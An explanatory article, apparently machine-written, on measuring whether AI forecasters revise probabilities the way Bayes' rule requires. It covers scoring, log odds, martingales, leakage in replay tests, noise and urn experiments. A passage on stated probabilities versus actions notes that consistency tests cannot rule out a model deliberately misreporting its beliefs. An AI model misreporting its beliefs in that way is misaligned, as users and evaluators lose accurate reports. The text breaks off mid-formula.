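# Testing whether AI forecasters update like Bayesian reasoners

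## What Bayesian updating requires of a forecaster

An AI forecaster is a language model, with or without search tools, that gives probabilities for future events. It might put the chance of an interest-rate cut in March at 35%, then raise it to 50% a week later, after a weak jobs report. A Bayesian reasoner revises probabilities by Bayes' rule, which determines how far a piece of evidence should move a starting probability. Testing whether the forecaster updates this way means checking whether the jobs report justified any change, whether that change should have been a rise, and whether 15 percentage points was the right amount.

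AI forecasters are now nearly as accurate as the best human forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). In July 2026, Forecasting Research's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accuracy. The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, so it relies on extrapolation. Neither comparison directly tests how the systems change their probabilities when something happens.

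### Questions, resolution and the Brier score

A forecasting question usually has a yes-or-no answer and a rule that names the source that will settle it. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) includes a question, posed as of July 1, 2026, about whether the first estimate of UK GDP growth for the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The question's resolution is the moment its answer is settled, in this case by the Office for National Statistics release of August 13. The dated probabilities that a forecaster gives between the question's opening and its resolution form a probability path.

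The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the forecast probability for question i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and lower is better. The score is "proper", meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually holds. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes that a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The best model Wang and colleagues evaluated had about 31% less squared error than this constant forecast, or a Brier score of roughly 0.17.

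A forecaster can score well because the questions are easy. If the events in a set happen 2% of the time, a forecaster who answers 2% to every question scores about 0.02 without reading anything about them. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares models with a base-rate forecast and does not take a low score as proof that a model extracted information from the question.

A bigger problem for testing updating is that a score computed on the last forecast ignores the earlier ones. Two forecasters might both start at 50% and end at 80%, one by way of 60% and 70%, the other by jumping to 95%, dropping to 20% and climbing back. Their final Brier scores would be identical whatever the outcome. Scoring every date would separate them, but it would still reward whoever happened to lean towards the eventual outcome. A single outcome is also weak evidence about whether the 95% forecast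 was reasonable when it was made.

AI forecasters' probabilities do sometimes swing widely. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) recorded the probabilities of AI forecasters at intervals while they researched a question. When asked whether the word "Leprechaun" would be spoken in a television episode, one model began at 4% because the word is uncommon, then rose to 94% and 95%. The word was spoken, so the last probability earns a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0025. When asked whether a price would reach $188 in a given week, another model gave 98% after finding a daily high of $189.33, then fell to 58%, 47% and 45% after finding that only prices after the market's creation counted. The drop mostly corrected the model's misreading of the question rather than responding to news about the price, and any test of updating has to separate such corrections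 from reactions to events.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) argue in *Martingale Score* that scoring by outcomes does not show how a model arrived at its answer, and so gives little basis for predicting whether the method will work on unfamiliar problems.

### Bayes' rule in odds and log odds

Suppose the question is whether a parliament will pass a bill by the end of the month, and a forecaster gives 40%. Then a committee schedules a vote. Assume that 60% of bills that pass in time have a scheduled vote by this stage, against 20% of bills that do not pass. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it will not, here 60/20 = 3. Bayes' rule is simplest when stated in odds, the probability of the event divided by the probability of its absence:

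posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A forecaster's prior is its probability for an event before seeing the evidence, and its posterior is its probability afterward. Bayes' rule requires the forecaster to multiply its prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the event happens than if it doesn't. Suppose the ratio is 3. A forecaster with a prior of 40%, or odds of 2 to 3, should move to odds of 6 to 3, which is 67%. A forecaster with a prior of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, should move to 27 to 1, which is 96%.

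So the same evidence moves one forecaster by 27 percentage points and the other by 6, and both have updated correctly. Measured in percentage points, the first seems to have reacted four times as strongly. Log odds remove this distortion. The log odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1−p)), and multiplying the odds by 3 adds ln 3, or 1.10, to the log odds. The first forecaster goes from −0.41 to 0.69 and the second from 2.20 to 3.30, a shift of 1.10 in each case. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* gives another example, with five independent pieces of evidence that each have a likelihood ratio of 2. Starting from 50%, the probability rises to 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and 97%. The steps shrink from 17 points to 3, while the log odds rise by the same amount each time.

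The strength of a piece of evidence is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. It is positive for evidence that favours the event, negative for evidence against it, and zero for irrelevant text. Strengths can be added only if each is calculated given the evidence already counted. For example, a second newspaper report of the same committee schedule adds almost nothing, however prominent it is.

Overreaction and underreaction can now have exact meanings. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, put a weight w on the evidence:

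new log odds = old log odds + w × evidence strength

A Bayesian has w = 1. A forecaster with w above 1 overreacts, moving further than the evidence warrants, and one with w below 1 underreacts. With w = 2, the forecaster at 40% treats the committee's announcement as if its likelihood ratio were 9 and moves to 86%. With w = 0.5, it moves only to 54%. A forecaster with negative w moves in the wrong direction. If the evidence strength is zero, the forecast should stay where it is, because any weight multiplied by zero is zero.

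Bayes' rule can also be used to calculate the likelihood ratio that would justify a given revision. The jump from 4% to 94% on "Leprechaun" requires evidence about 376 times as probable if the word will be spoken as if it will not. The later step from 94% to 95% requires a ratio of only 1.2. A plot summary that mentions a leprechaun might well have a ratio in the hundreds, but a rumour that the episode had an Irish theme would not. The final score of 0.0025 is the same whichever of these prompted the jump.

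A bad prior and an overreaction can even cancel out. Suppose the right starting probability for the bill was 60%, so the committee's announcement should have raised it to 82%. A forecaster that wrongly started at 40% and then overreacted, treating the likelihood ratio as 6.75 instead of 3, would also arrive at 82%. On the next question, if it started with a sound prior, the same overreaction would make its forecast wrong.

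### The martingale property

Under Bayes' rule, a forecaster's expected future probability equals its present one, so it cannot expect its probability to rise or fall on average. Probability theorists call a series with this property a martingale. If a forecaster at 40% expected to be at 50% next week on average, it would already have grounds for saying 50% today.

In the bill example, the forecaster is at 40% before the committee announces anything. The chance of a scheduled vote is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 36%, and a scheduled vote would raise the forecast to 67%. The chance of no scheduled vote is 64%, and its absence would be mild evidence against the bill, lowering the forecast to 25%. The average of the two possible forecasts, weighted by their chances, is 0.36 × 67% + 0.64 × 25%, which equals the original 40%.

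The average change a Bayesian forecaster expects in a probability is zero, but the direction of the change can be predictable. A fall can be much likelier than a rise if the rise would be correspondingly larger. The informal description of this property, that the direction of updates is unpredictable, is therefore slightly too strong. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, give the example of a politician who will win only by reaching election day without a gaffe. With three weeks left and an even chance of a gaffe each week, the probability of a win is 12.5%. Each week without a gaffe doubles it, to 25%, 50% and finally 100%, while a gaffe drops it to zero. Every forecast on the winning path is correct, even though the path, seen alone, looks like the work of a forecaster who updated too slowly and kept edging up.

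A single series of forecasts therefore rarely shows that a forecaster is not Bayesian. As Augenblick and Rabin point out, a Bayesian who gives an event 5% will still end at 100% one time in twenty. Over many questions, though, it is evidence against Bayesian updating if the current forecast predicts the average revision. Statistical tests can look for this pattern without anyone rating the news.

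### Coherence, calibration and agreement with people

The bill example took its likelihoods as given. With real news, the forecaster isn't told how often committees schedule votes on bills that go on to fail, so researchers need another way to determine the correct update. They use three standards, which are easy to confuse.

A coherence test checks whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other, so it doesn't require knowing the outcome or the true likelihoods. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) ask a model for its prior, for the probability of the evidence if the event happens and if it does not, and for its posterior. They then compute what the posterior should have been from the other three answers. If a model gives the bill a 40% chance of passing, and gives the evidence a 60% chance if the bill passes and a 20% chance if it does not, its posterior should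 be 67%. An answer of 80% would be incoherent whether or not the bill passes.

In this literature, "belief" means an elicited probability, either the number a model gives when asked or a number read from its output. Atwell and colleagues say explicitly that they do not assume such numbers match any inner state, and the tests do not require this assumption.

Models have differed a good deal in how coherently they update. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested small language models trained only to predict text. They plotted the models' changes in log odds against the log likelihood ratios implied by the models' own probabilities. Perfect updating would give a slope of 1. The tabulated slopes ranged from 0.30 to 0.48, so these models moved less than half as far as their own likelihoods required. Those models are far behind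 current ones. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) gave modern reasoning models the hypotheses and priors for controlled inference tasks, and found that they came very close to the correct posterior and that their remaining errors were numerical slips. If a current model updates badly on the news, arithmetic is therefore unlikely to be the cause. Judging how probable a news item would be under each outcome is much harder, and coherence does not test it, because a model can be entirely coherent with likelihoods that are wrong.

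A forecaster is calibrated if events it puts at 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise at every other probability. Wang and colleagues measure calibration by sorting forecasts into ten equal-width bins, finding the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that happened, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. They report this beside the Brier score because an overconfident forecaster can still get a good Brier score. For example, a forecaster that says 99% for events that happen 90% of the time has an expected Brier score of 0.098, only slightly worse than the 0.090 it would get by saying 90%. But someone using that forecast to decide whether to insure against the event not happening would think the risk was 1% when it is 10%.

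Calibration alone does not show that a forecaster updates on evidence. If 30% of the questions in a set resolve as yes, a forecaster who answers 30% to all of them every day until resolution is calibrated without ever updating. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) examines whether a model's successive predictions are consistent with one another, but not its calibration or outside performance.

The remaining standard is agreement with human forecasters, which uses a crowd's average or a market price as a stand-in for the correct update. Two forecasters can be equally accurate and still disagree. If one gives two events probabilities of 80% and 60%, the other gives them 60% and 80%, and both events happen, the forecasters have the same Brier score despite disagreeing on each event. Wang and colleagues found that leading agents were about as accurate as the market consensus on 54 questions linked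 to the prediction market Polymarket, but this leaves open whether the agents' forecasts and the market price would move together on the same news. Agreement can also be a mistake, since one of the recurring errors they traced was following a public consensus that turned out to be wrong.

A model that copied the market price every morning would agree perfectly with people and be about as well calibrated as the market. But its answers about how probable the latest news was under each outcome could still imply a very different revision from the one it had just made.

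## Recording a model's probabilities over time

Two researchers can ask the same model the same question every day for a month and record different probabilities. One might show the model its forecast from the previous day, while the other starts each day without any earlier forecasts. Choices like this can make the model seem to update too little or too much, even before anyone compares its revisions with the news.

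### Live forecasting and replay

In live forecasting, the researcher asks about events whose outcome nobody knows yet and records each probability with its date. Information from after the forecast date can't reach the model because it doesn't exist yet. But collecting a series of probabilities for a question about next year's election takes a year, and the model may change in that time. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) points out that repeated queries are comparable only if the model's distribution of answers stays the same over time.

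Researchers therefore often replay the past. They give the model documents published up to some earlier date, tell it that this date is today, ask for a probability, and then move the date forward. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed January to March 2026 with 330 questions and a stored archive of 7.36 million news articles. The models could open only articles published by the simulated day and had no web access. A replay takes hours or days, and researchers can repeat it with one thing changed.

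The main danger in a replay is leakage, where information from after the simulated date reaches the model. Some of it comes through training. If a model's training data run to December and the simulated date is June, the model has learned from six months of text written after that date. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, stress that later articles can reveal the outcome indirectly, even if the forecasting question itself never appears in them. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that restricting a model to documents from before a given date does not remove this risk.

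Choosing questions that resolved after the model's stated training cutoff helps, but stated cutoffs are approximate. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 denied knowing of a Biden–Xi meeting that year. When the prompt gave its cutoff as November, it supplied the correct date, November 15. The model may have guessed the date, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. The model's release date is a safer limit, provided the developer does not later change the weights or add recent facts to the system prompt.

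Search is the other main way later information can reach the model. Pages can be updated without a change to their publication date, and an old article may carry a sidebar of new headlines. Even a correctly dated result can reveal something about later events, because current search engines rank old pages using information from after they were published. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently.

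The choice of questions can also reveal their answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher in 2025 includes the question because its answer is known. The answer must be no, because a yes could not have been confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which either answer could have been confirmed by the time of the evaluation.

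Leakage makes a model look more accurate, but its effect on updating depends on the route. Zhang and Stadie model leakage from training as a pull towards the outcome:

recorded forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

The outcome is 1 or 0, and w is the share of the gap that the leaked information closes. In the previous section's example, the bill's probability of passing should rise from 40% to 67% when the committee schedules a vote. If the bill eventually passed and w is 0.3 on both dates, the recorded forecasts are 58% and 77%. The shift in log odds is 0.87 instead of 1.10, so a forecaster that handled the news perfectly appears to underreact. A leak through search can have the opposite effect. If Tuesday's search results include an article from the following week, the forecast jumps on a day with no news, and the jump looks like an overreaction.

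### Detecting and limiting leakage

A common check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions that resolved before its training cutoff with its scores on later ones. Zhang and Stadie showed that this check is unreliable. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no outcome could have been in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older half of the questions, the pattern that auditors take for leakage. This is probably because models legitimately know more about the world close to their cutoff.

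They instead look for a sudden jump in performance exactly at the cutoff, assuming that legitimate knowledge fades gradually. To test this, they trained two copies of a model on the same news-style documents, but removed the outcomes for one copy. At the artificial cutoff, the jump was 0.052 on the Brier scale for the copy that had seen outcomes and 0.012 for the other. They then compared GPT-5.5 with archived forecasts that related models had made in real time, and found a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff. In a less sensitive comparison with models from other families, they found no significant jump for GPT-5.5 or three other models.

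A simpler test is to give the model only a date and ask about an outcome reported only in text written after that date. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) applies this test to economic forecasting. Random guessing is the wrong benchmark because a model that was not trained on the outcome can still do better than chance by predicting, for example, that a bill will fail, since most do.

Search leakage is easier to inspect, because the researcher can read what the model retrieved. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, combined a search engine's date filter with a language model that checked the content of each result. The system also cut off data tools at the forecast date and blocked web pages that might show the answer. A second language model audited the results that reached the forecaster and found that 1.5% contained information from after the forecast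 date. These results were spread over 14 of the 76 questions that used web search. The filter also removed 30% of the clean results, which matters for a test of updating because a forecaster that never received an article will seem to have ignored it.

### Fresh and carried-forward forecasts

On the second day of a path, the researcher must decide whether to show the model its first forecast. A fresh forecast starts in a new context containing only the question and the documents available that day. A carried-forward forecast starts from the previous probability, usually with the model's notes, and the model either keeps or revises that probability.

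Models that carry their forecasts forward can be slow to revise them. Goel and colleagues had GPT-5.5 maintain its forecasts day by day through the replay, and its top-ranked answer was right on 24.8% of questions. When they asked it about each question separately, one day before resolution and without showing it earlier forecasts, it was right on 31.2%. Anchoring on old forecasts may explain part of the gap, but the separate prompts also made the model concentrate on one question at a time. In another experiment, they started several models from the weakest model's forecasts. None recovered enough to score better than making no forecast, even though they received feedback that the initial forecasts were scoring badly.

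Some inertia in a model's forecasts comes from the software around the model. In early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models submitted forecasts on the first day and then only advanced the calendar, so Goel and colleagues added prompts encouraging them to update. An unchanged forecast recorded without such prompts may only mean that the model never looked at the question again, but once the prompts are added, researchers can no longer tell from the record whether the model would have revised its forecast unasked.

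Fresh forecasts, made without seeing earlier ones, prevent anchoring, so they can hide inertia that would appear in normal use. They can also swing when nothing has happened, for example if Monday's search finds an optimistic article and Tuesday's a pessimistic one, both a month old. Goel and colleagues found that when searches returned weak or stale evidence, agents with notes often kept a sensible earlier forecast, while agents without notes reasoned from scratch and moved too far. Fresh forecasts can also create false inertia if the search keeps returning the same old background articles or the model defaults to the same number every day.

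The carried-forward path is the better choice if people will use the forecaster with its memory. A fresh path shows how the model forecasts from each day's information without its own past answers. Recording both on the same dates is worthwhile if the budget allows. A researcher can also alter the earlier forecast to measure directly how much it influences the new one. If showing 60% instead of 40%, with identical documents, raises the new forecast by 10 points, half of the difference has carried over. This is not necessarily irrational, since the earlier forecast may summarise research that is no longer available to the model.

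### Ways of reading the probability

The usual method is to ask the model for a probability. This works with any model and gives the figure that a user would see, but the model may not act consistently with the probability it states.

Another method reads the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words. Zhang and Stadie did this in their training experiment, using "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" has a probability of 0.36 and "No" 0.24, the implied forecast is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.24), or 60%. This gives a finely graded forecast, but many commercial models do not provide these probabilities. Also, a model that reasons at length before answering has often reached a conclusion before it writes "Yes" or "No", which pushes the forecast towards 0 or 100%. Some measures based on token probabilities do not give the probability of the event. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update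 their Forecasts with New Information?*, averaged the probabilities of all the words in an answer, which measures the model's confidence in its wording.

A second model can also read the reasoning and estimate the probability it implies. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used such a judge on models choosing chemistry and biology experiments. The judge's estimates correlated at 0.76 with beliefs inferred from the models' choices. This method is useful when a model never states a number, but the judge adds its own errors and may be influenced by the conclusion at the end of the reasoning.

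The remaining option is to infer the probability from bets or other actions. A model that pays 60 cents for a contract worth $1 if the bill passes presumably puts the chance of passage above 60%. One purchase gives only a lower bound, so tracking a revision of a few percentage points requires offering the contract at many prices. The model's bets also depend on how it weighs gains against losses.

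In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' stated probabilities match their actions. They gave four models patient details from four diagnostic tasks. In one conversation they asked for the probability that the patient had the condition, and in a separate one they asked the model to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability reflected all the information the model used to choose an action, then adding the action to that probability would not improve a prediction of whether the patient had the condition.

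Knowing the action reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis in all 16 combinations of model and task, though not by much for the strongest models. The average reduction was about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek R1, compared with 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the actions shifted consistently as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in nine combinations, and only one showed a clear violation. A good result on both tests means that the actions are compatible with the stated probabilities, but it does not rule out deliberate misreporting.

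So a strong model's stated numbers are a reasonable basis for a probability path, at least if these medical results carry over to forecasting. A model's actions don't necessarily show its beliefs more accurately. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied agents moving through simple grid worlds and found that the agents often represented information about the task more reliably than their behaviour reflected. The method has to stay the same along the whole path, because switching from stated numbers to token probabilities halfway through would look like a revision of the forecast.

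### Repeated readings and measurement noise

Language models usually give somewhat different answers to the same prompt, so a recorded probability can change without any new information. Repeating the forecast with nothing changed gives an estimate of this measurement noise.

*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes a system that lists the factors bearing on a question and assigns each a likelihood ratio. Across five complete runs on 50 Polymarket questions, the standard deviation averaged 4.1 percentage points with GPT-5.4 and 3.9 with GPT-5.4-mini. When different runs described the same factor in different words, the ratios were close in size but consistent in direction in only 86% to 88% of cases. In tests by Yamin and colleagues, telling the stronger models that squared error would determine their score changed their probabilities about as much as asking again. The added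 wording had a considerably larger effect on Llama 4 Scout.

The design of the forecaster can affect the variation between runs more than the model does. Murphy's system keeps a written summary of the evidence and a running probability as it searches. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, removing that summary raised the standard deviation on market questions from 3.0 points to 9.4. With GPT-5.4, the summary slightly increased the variation. All these runs had the market price in the prompt, which probably reduced the variation. The standard deviation on a single question can be much larger. It was 20 points across five runs of Murphy's system on whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025, because the runs had followed different search results.

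Some reports describe stability as a share of variance, but even a high share can leave enough noise to hide small revisions. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) made three identical calls for each of 6,075 survey responses and found that about 96% of the variance lay between responses, not between calls. If forecasts on a set of yes-or-no questions had the same split and an overall standard deviation of 25 points, the noise in one reading would have a standard deviation of 5 points. That hardly matters for telling likely events from unlikely ones, but it can hide a daily revision of 3 points.

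Averaging reduces the noise. If one reading has a standard deviation of σ, the average of n independent readings has

standard deviation of the average = σ / √n

If single readings have a standard deviation (σ) of 5 points, the average of five has a standard error of 5/√5, or 2.2 points. A revision is the difference between the probabilities on two dates, so it contains the noise of both. This multiplies the noise by √2, to 7.1 points for single readings and 3.2 points for averages of five. Noise left in the recorded probabilities also biases several tests of updating, so later analysis requires the noise estimate as well as the average.

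The formula holds only for independent readings. Five answers based on the same search results have the same omissions, and averaging won't remove them. If the readings have a correlation of 0.3, the average of five has a standard deviation of 3.3 points instead of 2.2. To include the noise from searching, the researcher has to repeat the search as well as the answer, before any real news arrives. Repeating only the final answer from the same documents isolates the model's own variation. Five readings also give a poor estimate of σ for any one date, so it makes sense to average the variances over many dates and similar questions.

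If the later tests use log odds, the noise should be calculated in log odds too, because a 5-percentage-point spread is 0.20 in log odds between 50% and 55% but 0.75 between 90% and 95%.

### Rounding, limits and failed runs

A model that answers in multiples of 5 can turn a gradual change into a jump. If its forecasts should be 41%, 42%, 43% and 44% on successive days, it will report 40%, 40%, 45% and 45%. Yuan and colleagues asked for a score from 1 to 10, on which the smallest possible revision is about 10 percentage points. A scale like that can't show whether a model responded correctly to a poll that should move its forecast by 3 points. Asking for a percentage with one decimal place is better, though the model may still tend to give round numbers.

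Repeated readings help only if they vary. For example, three answers of 40% and two of 45% average 42%. But a model may keep giving the same default. When *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior* (2025) asked the older GPT-4o for the standard deviation of a correlation, the answer was 0.1 in 46 of 50 cases. A noise estimate near zero would have reflected the model's habit of answering 0.1 rather than the precision of its answers.

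Software can distort the path too. Murphy's system limits submitted probabilities to between 2% and 98%, so it cannot record a rise from 98% to 99.5%, which requires a likelihood ratio of about 4. Some of Murphy's earlier experiments recorded failed runs as 50%. One such failure would make a steady 80% forecast appear to fall 30 points and recover the next day, so the log should leave failed runs blank.

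### Market prices in the prompt

Many forecasting systems include the current market price in the prompt, which improves their accuracy. On the market questions in Murphy's evaluation, submitting the market price as the forecast scored 81.5, on a scale where 100 is perfect and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50. Murphy's full system scored 83.8, and the difference was not statistically significant.

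The market price complicates a test of updating because it already reflects other people's reaction to the news. Suppose a model's own estimate stays at 40% whatever it reads, and its forecast is the average of that estimate and the price. When good news lifts the market from 50% to 70%, the forecast rises from 45% to 55%. It moves on the right day and in the right direction, although the news had no effect on the model's own estimate. If the researcher also uses that market as the reference forecast, the stand-in for the correct update, the model will appear to agree with it.

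Models drift towards a crowd forecast when shown one. Goel and colleagues ran three copies of DeepSeek V3.2 together and showed each the group's average forecast. The copies' forecasts converged, even though the scoring rewarded informative departures from the average. When copies ran separately, their forecasts moved apart.

A market price is often good evidence, and a Bayesian would take it into account. But a researcher who wants to know how a model responds to news should leave the price out, block prediction-market sites, and check the retrieved articles for quoted odds. If the forecaster normally sees a price, the researcher can run it twice on the same documents, once with the true price and once with an altered one. If lowering the displayed price from 70% to 50% lowers the forecast by 10 points, about half of any market movement will show up in the model's recorded probabilities.

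### What the log must hold

Each reading needs its own row, even if the analysis will use only the daily average, because the raw readings can't be recovered from averages or rounded figures.

| Field | What to store |
|---|---|
| Question | Exact wording, opening date, resolution rule and any later changes to either |
| Time | The simulated date, if there is one, and the actual time of the query |
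| Model | Exact version, stated training cutoff, release date, reasoning setting and sampling settings |
| Prompt | Full text, including the system prompt |
| Earlier forecast | The probability and notes shown to the model, or a mark that it saw none |
| Evidence | Search queries and the full text of every document retrieved, with its publication date and retrieval time |
| Market price | The price shown, its source and time, or a mark that the prompt contained none |
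| Raw answer | The complete output and the probability before any rounding, limits or averaging |
| Method of reading | Stated number, token probabilities, judge or action, with the judge's version and prompt if there was one |
| Repetition | The run's number, and whether it repeated the search or reused the same documents |
| Failure | A blank probability and the reason for it |
| Resolution | The outcome, the date it was settled and the source that settled it |

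## Testing the model first where the correct update is known

Researchers can calculate the correct update when the evidence is a card drawn from a deck of known composition. If a forecaster moves from 40% to 60% after a minister resigns, they can only argue about whether the resignation justified 20 points. A model that gets the cards wrong has trouble applying evidence even when it knows how strong the evidence is. If it handles the cards correctly but still goes wrong on the resignation, it has probably misjudged the news.

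### The urn test

Psychologists traditionally ran this test with urns or bags of coloured chips. Augenblick and colleagues used cards on a computer. Suppose a Green deck is 60% diamonds and 40% spades, and a Purple deck is 40% diamonds and 60% spades. The computer picks one deck at random, draws a card from it and shows a diamond. The participant then gives the probability that the deck is Green.

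The prior odds are 1 and the likelihood ratio is 60/40, so the probability should go from 50% to 60%. In general, a signal of accuracy p points to the right deck with probability p, and one such signal should move a 50% prior to p. Its evidence strength is

S = ln(p / (1 − p))

The researcher can set S to any value by changing the decks. If both decks contain 50% diamonds, the card carries no information and the forecast should not move, so the item serves as a placebo.

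When the prior is 50%, the correct answer may be a number already in the prompt, and a language model could get full marks by copying it. Some items should therefore use a different prior. If the Green deck has a prior probability of 20%, the diamond should raise it only to 27%. A model that still answers 60% has ignored the prior.

### Weak signals and strong signals

Experiments of this kind have mostly found that people update their beliefs too little. However, Augenblick and colleagues point out that a standard survey of the field lists over 500 versions of the symmetric test, none of which used a signal less than 60% accurate. Much of the news a forecaster reads is a weaker signal than that.

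They therefore tested 500 people on 16 signal strengths, with accuracies from 50.5% to about 95%. Participants changed their estimates too much after weak signals and too little after strong ones, and treated the weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were. On the placebo cards, 96% of answers stayed at exactly 50%, so the overreaction to weak signals was not simply a habit of changing the estimate after every card.

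A curve with two parameters fits the answers well:

perceived strength = k × S^b, with k = 0.88 and b = 0.76

A Bayesian would have k = 1 and b = 1. Because b is below 1, perceived strength grows more slowly than true strength. A 55% signal has a strength of 0.20 and a perceived strength of 0.88 × 0.20^0.76 = 0.26, or a probability of 56.5%. A 90% signal has a strength of 2.20 and a perceived strength of 1.60, so the curve predicts an answer of about 83%. The last column of the table shows perceived strength divided by true strength, which is the weight w in the log-odds form of Bayes' rule.

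| Signal accuracy and correct answer | True strength | Perceived strength | Answer on the curve | Weight w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 0.02 | 0.045 | 51.1% | 2.25 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.26 | 56.5% | 1.29 |
| 64% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 64% | 1.00 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.95 | 72% | 0.86 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.60 | 83% | 0.73 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 2.00 | 88% | 0.68 |

People switch from overreacting to underreacting at a signal strength near 64%. Researchers who used only signals of 75% and above would conclude that people underreact, while those who used only signals of 55% and below would conclude that people overreact. A test of a language model can mislead in the same way if all its signals have similar strengths.

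The error on a 55% signal is only 1.5 percentage points, but such errors can add up. Ten independent 55% signals in the same direction should take a forecaster from 50% to 88%. If the forecaster misperceives each one as the curve predicts, it ends at 93%. The 93% figure assumes the signals arrive one at a time. When participants saw three cards together, they gave too little weight to the number of cards.

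Augenblick and colleagues attribute the curve to people judging only roughly how informative a signal is and so pulling their estimate towards a typical strength. This makes weak signals seem stronger and strong signals weaker. Consistent with this, participants who did better on a short test of reflective reasoning, and those with more practice, made smaller errors with both weak and strong signals. The stakes were low, with five randomly chosen people competing for a bonus of $100 instead of $10, but the researchers found a similar pattern in betting and options prices.

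A language model may not have the same curve as people. A model that writes out the calculation doesn't need a rough sense of what 55% means. A model that answers immediately might also be imprecise, but not necessarily in the same way.

### Language models on problems with known answers

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on ten belief questions that psychologists had designed for people. The models were versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, up to the GPT-4o, Claude 3, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 generations. The researchers asked each question 100 times and classified the answers as rational, as the usual human error, or as neither. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered mostly rationally on all ten questions, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on eight, and Llama 3 70B on five. Smaller and older models did worse. Gemini 1.0 Pro, for example, answered only two questions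 correctly.

The questions on base rates and sample size come closest to the urn test. GPT-4 answered the base-rate question rationally in all 100 runs, while Claude 3 Opus never did. On one of the three sample-size questions, GPT-4 gave the typical human wrong answer every time. When a model's answers are this uniform, 100 runs reveal little more than one, so a good test needs many different questions. Scoring answers only as rational or not also can't produce a curve like the human one, because it doesn't record how far a wrong answer was from the right one.

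A second task by Bini and colleagues does measure the size of the error. A computer generated series in which each value retains a fraction of the previous one and adds a random shock:

xₜ = ρxₜ₋₁ + εₜ

If ρ is 0.2 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast of the next value is 10. A forecaster who acts as if ρ were 0.5 will say 25, an overreaction to the latest value. The models saw a chart of 40 values and forecast the next ones, and the researchers calculated the ρ their forecasts implied. For the next value, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to the true ρ. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which the study treats as the smaller versions, implied too high a ρ, especially when the true one was low. Even the large models made this error when forecasting five steps ahead. Telling them more about the process made their forecasts worse.

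By late 2026 these models are several generations old. In newer studies, performance depends heavily on whether the model reasons before it answers. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, models that answered without reasoning could not reliably compute even a posterior with a simple exact formula, whatever their family or release year. In *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) studied how models gather evidence separately from how they draw conclusions from it, and found that extended reasoning greatly improved the conclusions. An AI forecaster may therefore pass an urn test when it reasons at length but fail it when a researcher asks for only a number to save money.

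Correct probabilities do not guarantee correct recommendations. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, language models given an investment task stated probabilities close to the Bayesian benchmark, but cues irrelevant to the payoffs changed which investment they recommended. A researcher who inferred the probabilities from those recommendations would have found an updating error that was not present in the stated probabilities.

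Farmer, Kochar and Lee (2026) studied how GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 revise the probabilities they give to candidate answers on difficult exam questions. Across 4,975 problems, they fitted a rule that, for two candidate answers, amounts to

new log odds = α × (old log odds + evidence strength)

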